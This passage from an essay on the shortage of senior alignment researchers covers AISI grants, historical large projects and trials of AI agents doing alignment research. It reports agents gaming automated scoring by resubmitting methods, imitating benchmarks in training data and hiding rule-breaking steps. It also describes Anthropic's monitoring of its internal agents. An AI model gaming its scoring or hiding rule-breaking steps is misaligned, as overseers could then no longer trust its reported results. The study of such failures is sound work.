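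Outsiders also need somebody to explain the problem. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides it into two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to build systems that don't try. This is much less specific than Serber's lectures, which set out what each group had to measure. AISI partly compensates with its researchers' time. UK AISI's *How to apply* says that shortlisted applicants would spend four weeks developing their proposals with a research sponsor, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers grant holders an expert to discuss ideas with.

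This may still be an efficient use of supervisors' time. AISI doesn't give figures for hours, but suppose each of the 60 projects takes one hour of an alignment expert's time a week. Those 60 hours would be enough to supervise only 15 juniors at four hours each. Even if each project took three hours, the same time would supervise only 45 juniors, and many of the 60 projects have several people working on them. The comparison holds only if the academics need advice about alignment and little else. An economist who spends two years on a question that no AI developer can use would have needed more supervision than these estimates allow.

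Recruiting within the field is harder. Irving said that AISI found it much easier to hire talented juniors than senior researchers, the reverse of what happened at Los Alamos. Resolution's founders acknowledge that new money is hard to spend partly because too few experienced researchers are available to join founding teams, and that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. They also don't plan to hire juniors who need a lot of mentoring. One founder, Daniel Murfet, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment, but several others came from AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. AISI had announced a second round of the project for summer 2026. By August it said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, and the departures may have been unrelated.

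### A large project later

In his post, Van Merwijk suggests that today's research could prepare for a large project even if it can't yet be run as one. He imagines that leading AI scientists and governments recognise the danger only a few months or years before somebody builds a system as capable as people. They set up a project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of the best AI scientists and many assistants. He doubted that 40 such scientists, starting from what was known when he wrote, could solve the problem in a few years, because he didn't think people could do enough of the conceptual work in parallel.

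The project would need a shared understanding of the problem and a rough plan for solving it, and van Merwijk thinks current research should aim to supply both. If so, the field should judge its leads partly by how much work they make possible for others. A lead who turned a vague worry about deception into measurements that 50 teams could make and combine would contribute more to such a project than one who published several good papers alone.

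This is also the best answer to Soares, who thinks that later generations in a science tend to follow the people whose early ideas worked. Leaders' efforts might not add up while they are still searching for an approach, and large teams might become useful once one of them has found it. However, one reader who agreed with Soares thought demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to reach that stage, and knew of no case of anyone shortening this. The bomb took less than seven years from the discovery of fission, but the physicists were applying a science that others had been developing for decades.

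Another of van Merwijk's readers proposed a way to persuade governments in time. Researchers would develop tools for reading an AI system's beliefs directly, then ask it whether giving it internet access would lead to catastrophe. An official who couldn't follow the theory might still understand the answer. But the official would have to trust the tools, and only the same experts could vouch for them.

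### Programmes that disappointed

People compare alignment to the bomb and the Moon landing because both programmes succeeded, so the comparison leaves out large programmes that had similar advantages and achieved less. Japan's government started the Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 to build machines that could reason, and spent roughly $400 million on it over ten years. The project had a central research institute, researchers on loan from the country's leading electronics companies and an agreed approach of running programs written as logical rules on many processors at once. Its researchers built working machines, but few people outside the project used them, partly because ordinary computers had improved quickly. The agreed approach made the work easy to divide, but it also meant that most of the researchers spent years on an approach the computer industry didn't take up.

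## Trials of AI systems doing research

AI agents are programs in which a language model writes code, runs it and decides what to do next. They can now do much of the work that alignment organisations give to junior researchers, such as building a scoring method or running the same test on ten models. Whether this eases a shortage of supervisors or makes it worse depends on how many problems the research lead still has to judge and how long each one takes.

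Suppose a lead has 20 hours a week for other people's work, and the team takes on eight problems a week. The team passes half of them to the lead, who spends three hours on each. It hands in the other half as solved, and the lead spends two hours checking each one. The table shows what could happen if the team starts using agents and passes only one problem in eight to the lead.

| | Problems a week | Passed up | Handed in as solved | Hours to check each | Lead's hours |
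|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors alone | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| With agents, same amount of work | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| With agents, twice as much work | 16 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 34 |
| With agents, twice as much work, mostly automatic scoring | 16 | 2 | 14 | 0.5 | 13 |

If the team takes on no more work than before, agents save the lead three hours a week. But agents make it easier to try things, so the team will probably try more. If the number of problems doubles, the lead needs 34 hours, even though fewer problems reach the lead unsolved. In that case, the lead saves time only if each check takes less than an hour.

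### Research that a computer can score

The best evidence that agents could save senior researchers' time comes from problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training). The work was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

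For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a way to train a small model and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If an automatic monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring rules. A method that failed to improve the model on even one benchmark scored zero, and the program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

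For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers for seven of the ten faults. They had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

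Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score and the researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

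They also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the agents' performance, so Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people had already fixed the goal, the tests and the rules. The choice of tests mattered, because methods the agents developed against a single benchmark didn't work more generally. People made most of the decisions that needed senior judgement before the agents started, much as physicists had worked out in advance which readings the operators at Oak Ridge should aim for.

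Automatic scoring kept the later workload small. Spending half an hour reading about each of 150 methods would take a lead 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. With a ranked list, the lead could read about the top five in two and a half hours.

A lead can rely on such a ranking only if agents can't cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The figure excludes any cheating the monitoring missed.

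A high score can also overstate how useful a method is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. In about a week, two researchers found methods that closed 23 per cent of that gap. Agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies use, so people still had to find out whether the method worked in practice.

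### What AI companies report about their own research

Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic calculated the figure from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI systems to judge AI work carries risks.

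The 26 per cent figure measures who does the work, not how long people spend supervising it. A lead who used to check one junior's experiment each week and now checks ten of Claude's would raise the percentage while having less time for anything else. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data in general may not show whether human oversight can keep up as AI research accelerates, and they propose measures of oversight as well as automation.

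The one figure Anthropic gives for human attention comes from its most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time. Each week a monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further automatic review and sent about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000, to people. Such screening lets a few people oversee a large amount of activity, as it did for George Low's change board in Apollo. But the system screens for dangerous behaviour, so it can miss a well-behaved agent that draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

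OpenAI has more direct evidence that fewer problems reach experienced colleagues. Several of its teams held sessions where researchers could get help with their experiments. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, reports that attendance fell during the year and that one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help. These questions probably suit AI agents well, since researchers can test whether a fix for a broken experiment works.

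Over about six months to July, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't say how long the interventions took or how senior the people were. An agent that needed only five minutes of help would save most of that time, but the saving would be much smaller if someone, possibly a more experienced person, spent two hours finding out where the agent had gone wrong.

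Agents have become more independent since then. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November update, estimates how often they succeeded on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent when launching them. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

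If someone has to check every attempt at a four-to-eight-hour task to find the sound ones, each sound result took nearly eight checks in March and about three in October. At half an hour per check, that is a fall from 3.8 hours of checking per sound result to 1.4. Total checking time can still rise if researchers give agents more work, and they are doing so. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

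### When reviewers can't keep up

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). He, Agarwal and colleagues studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026).

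| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that got any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share that got a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that got an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that the company accepted | 91% | 85% |

Each developer produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, but He and colleagues estimate that AI use accounted for about a 1.46-fold increase and other causes for the rest. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and handled the rest mainly by approving twice as many without comment.

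The company's developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of the changes afterwards. The old reviews may have been more thorough than necessary, or the automated reviewers may have caught the worst mistakes. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversed changes misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company got more output without an obvious loss of quality, but a direct check of the quality would have been stronger evidence.

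Anthropic has had similar trouble. It calls human code review a new bottleneck and says its employees now have far more ideas than it can pursue. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

Light review is also less risky for software than for research. When a change breaks a product, users usually complain. A mistaken conclusion that a model is honest may not cause visible trouble for years.

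### Open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

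The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. Even so, the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

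The agents also got dozens of rounds of AI feedback on their drafts. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults the authors later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. A junior researcher with the same reviews would probably have asked a supervisor what to do. The agents had nobody to ask, so the trial doesn't show how much better they would have done with an hour of a lead's time each day.

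Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that an AI system had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared. They plan to repeat the trials with newer models and more papers. They had tested only two because an expert needs days to grade each one properly, which suggests that agents producing a lot of such work would require a lot of senior time.

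A larger trial had more encouraging results. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November paper about 936 agents that produced 936 studies across 35 laboratories in twelve weeks. Raters who didn't know which studies came from agents rated the agents' studies higher than recent human papers for rigour, but lower for novelty and significance. At one day per study, an expert would need about four working years to judge all 936.

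Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Models can therefore help a researcher who is going wrong, but someone still has to recognise when that is happening.

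AI systems could also take over some of the reviewing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. About 82 per cent of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so AI reviewers would be useful on a panel. But three AI reviewers matched only about 46 per cent of a human panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two people. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human one, and several AI reviewers may miss the same mistake.

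Experts have lost a quick way to spot weak work. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to take clear, thorough writing as a sign of clear thinking and thorough research. AI systems can now write well about a bad experiment, so a lead who could once send back a muddled draft after five minutes may now have to examine the experiment itself.

### Which alignment work needs an expert to judge it

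*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, so people and agents may overlook the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing faults that benchmarks could measure. They contrast work on those faults with harder tasks, such as supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors.

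Most alignment projects contain some work that a computer can score and some that it can't.

| Work | What a computer can score | What needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up an experiment's code | Running time, and whether the output stays correct | Very little |
| Reducing a known fault, such as sycophancy | Benchmark results before and after training | Whether the benchmarks capture the fault |
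| Testing for a dangerous ability | Whether the model completes the task | Whether the task resembles the real danger |
| Explaining a model's inner workings | How well an explanation predicts activity inside the model | Whether the explanation covers what matters |
| Supervising a stronger model | Accuracy on questions with known answers | Whether the method works when nobody knows the answer |
| Starting a new research agenda | Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether the question and definitions are the right ones |

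Agents are most likely to save leads' time on work near the top of the table, which MATS would give to Iterators. For work near the bottom, an agent can still run the experiments, but a lead has to choose them and interpret the results. Cheap agents may also tempt organisations to do more of the work near the top because that work produces results quickly, even if the work near the bottom matters more.

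### What happens to junior researchers

Interviewees told MATS Research in late 2025 that senior engineers were far better than juniors at using AI tools. Seniors notice when an AI system has designed code badly and tell it what to change, while juniors often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it.

Data from He et al. support this only weakly. Adopting AI raised output by 42 per cent among senior engineers and 27 per cent among engineers one grade below, but the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison also measures the quantity of code, whereas the interviewees were talking mainly about its quality.

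The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and to care more about research taste. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems ran more of the daily experiments. Demand would then shift towards the kind of researcher who is hardest to train. Large companies can meet some of this demand by moving their own staff. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers switched to it.

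Replacing juniors with agents could shrink the supply of future leads. In the growth model's central example, replacing half of the juniors would eventually reduce growth from 18 per cent a year to 7. If each remaining junior also became half as likely to qualify as a senior, because agents did the work that used to teach them, the field would stop growing.

Juniors could also lose contact with experienced colleagues. The drop in attendance at OpenAI's help sessions may have saved senior staff time, but newcomers lost a chance to meet them. One Anthropic employee said that asking Claude instead of a colleague for a small favour is a missed opportunity to work together. When a reviewer at the software company approved code without comment, the developer learned nothing from the reviewer.

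But agents might also help juniors become leads sooner. A junior who can run a year's worth of experiments in a month gets far more practice at choosing questions and seeing which ones are unproductive. With half as many juniors, the field could still grow by 18 per cent a year if each junior were twice as likely to become senior in a given year. This doubling seems most plausible if a lead has time to discuss juniors' choices of question with them.

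None of these studies followed juniors long enough to see who became a lead. An organisation that stopped hiring juniors in 2027 might not notice a shortage of leads until 2029 or later. By then agents may be able to do much of a lead's work, but if they can't, the field will need several more years to train new leads.
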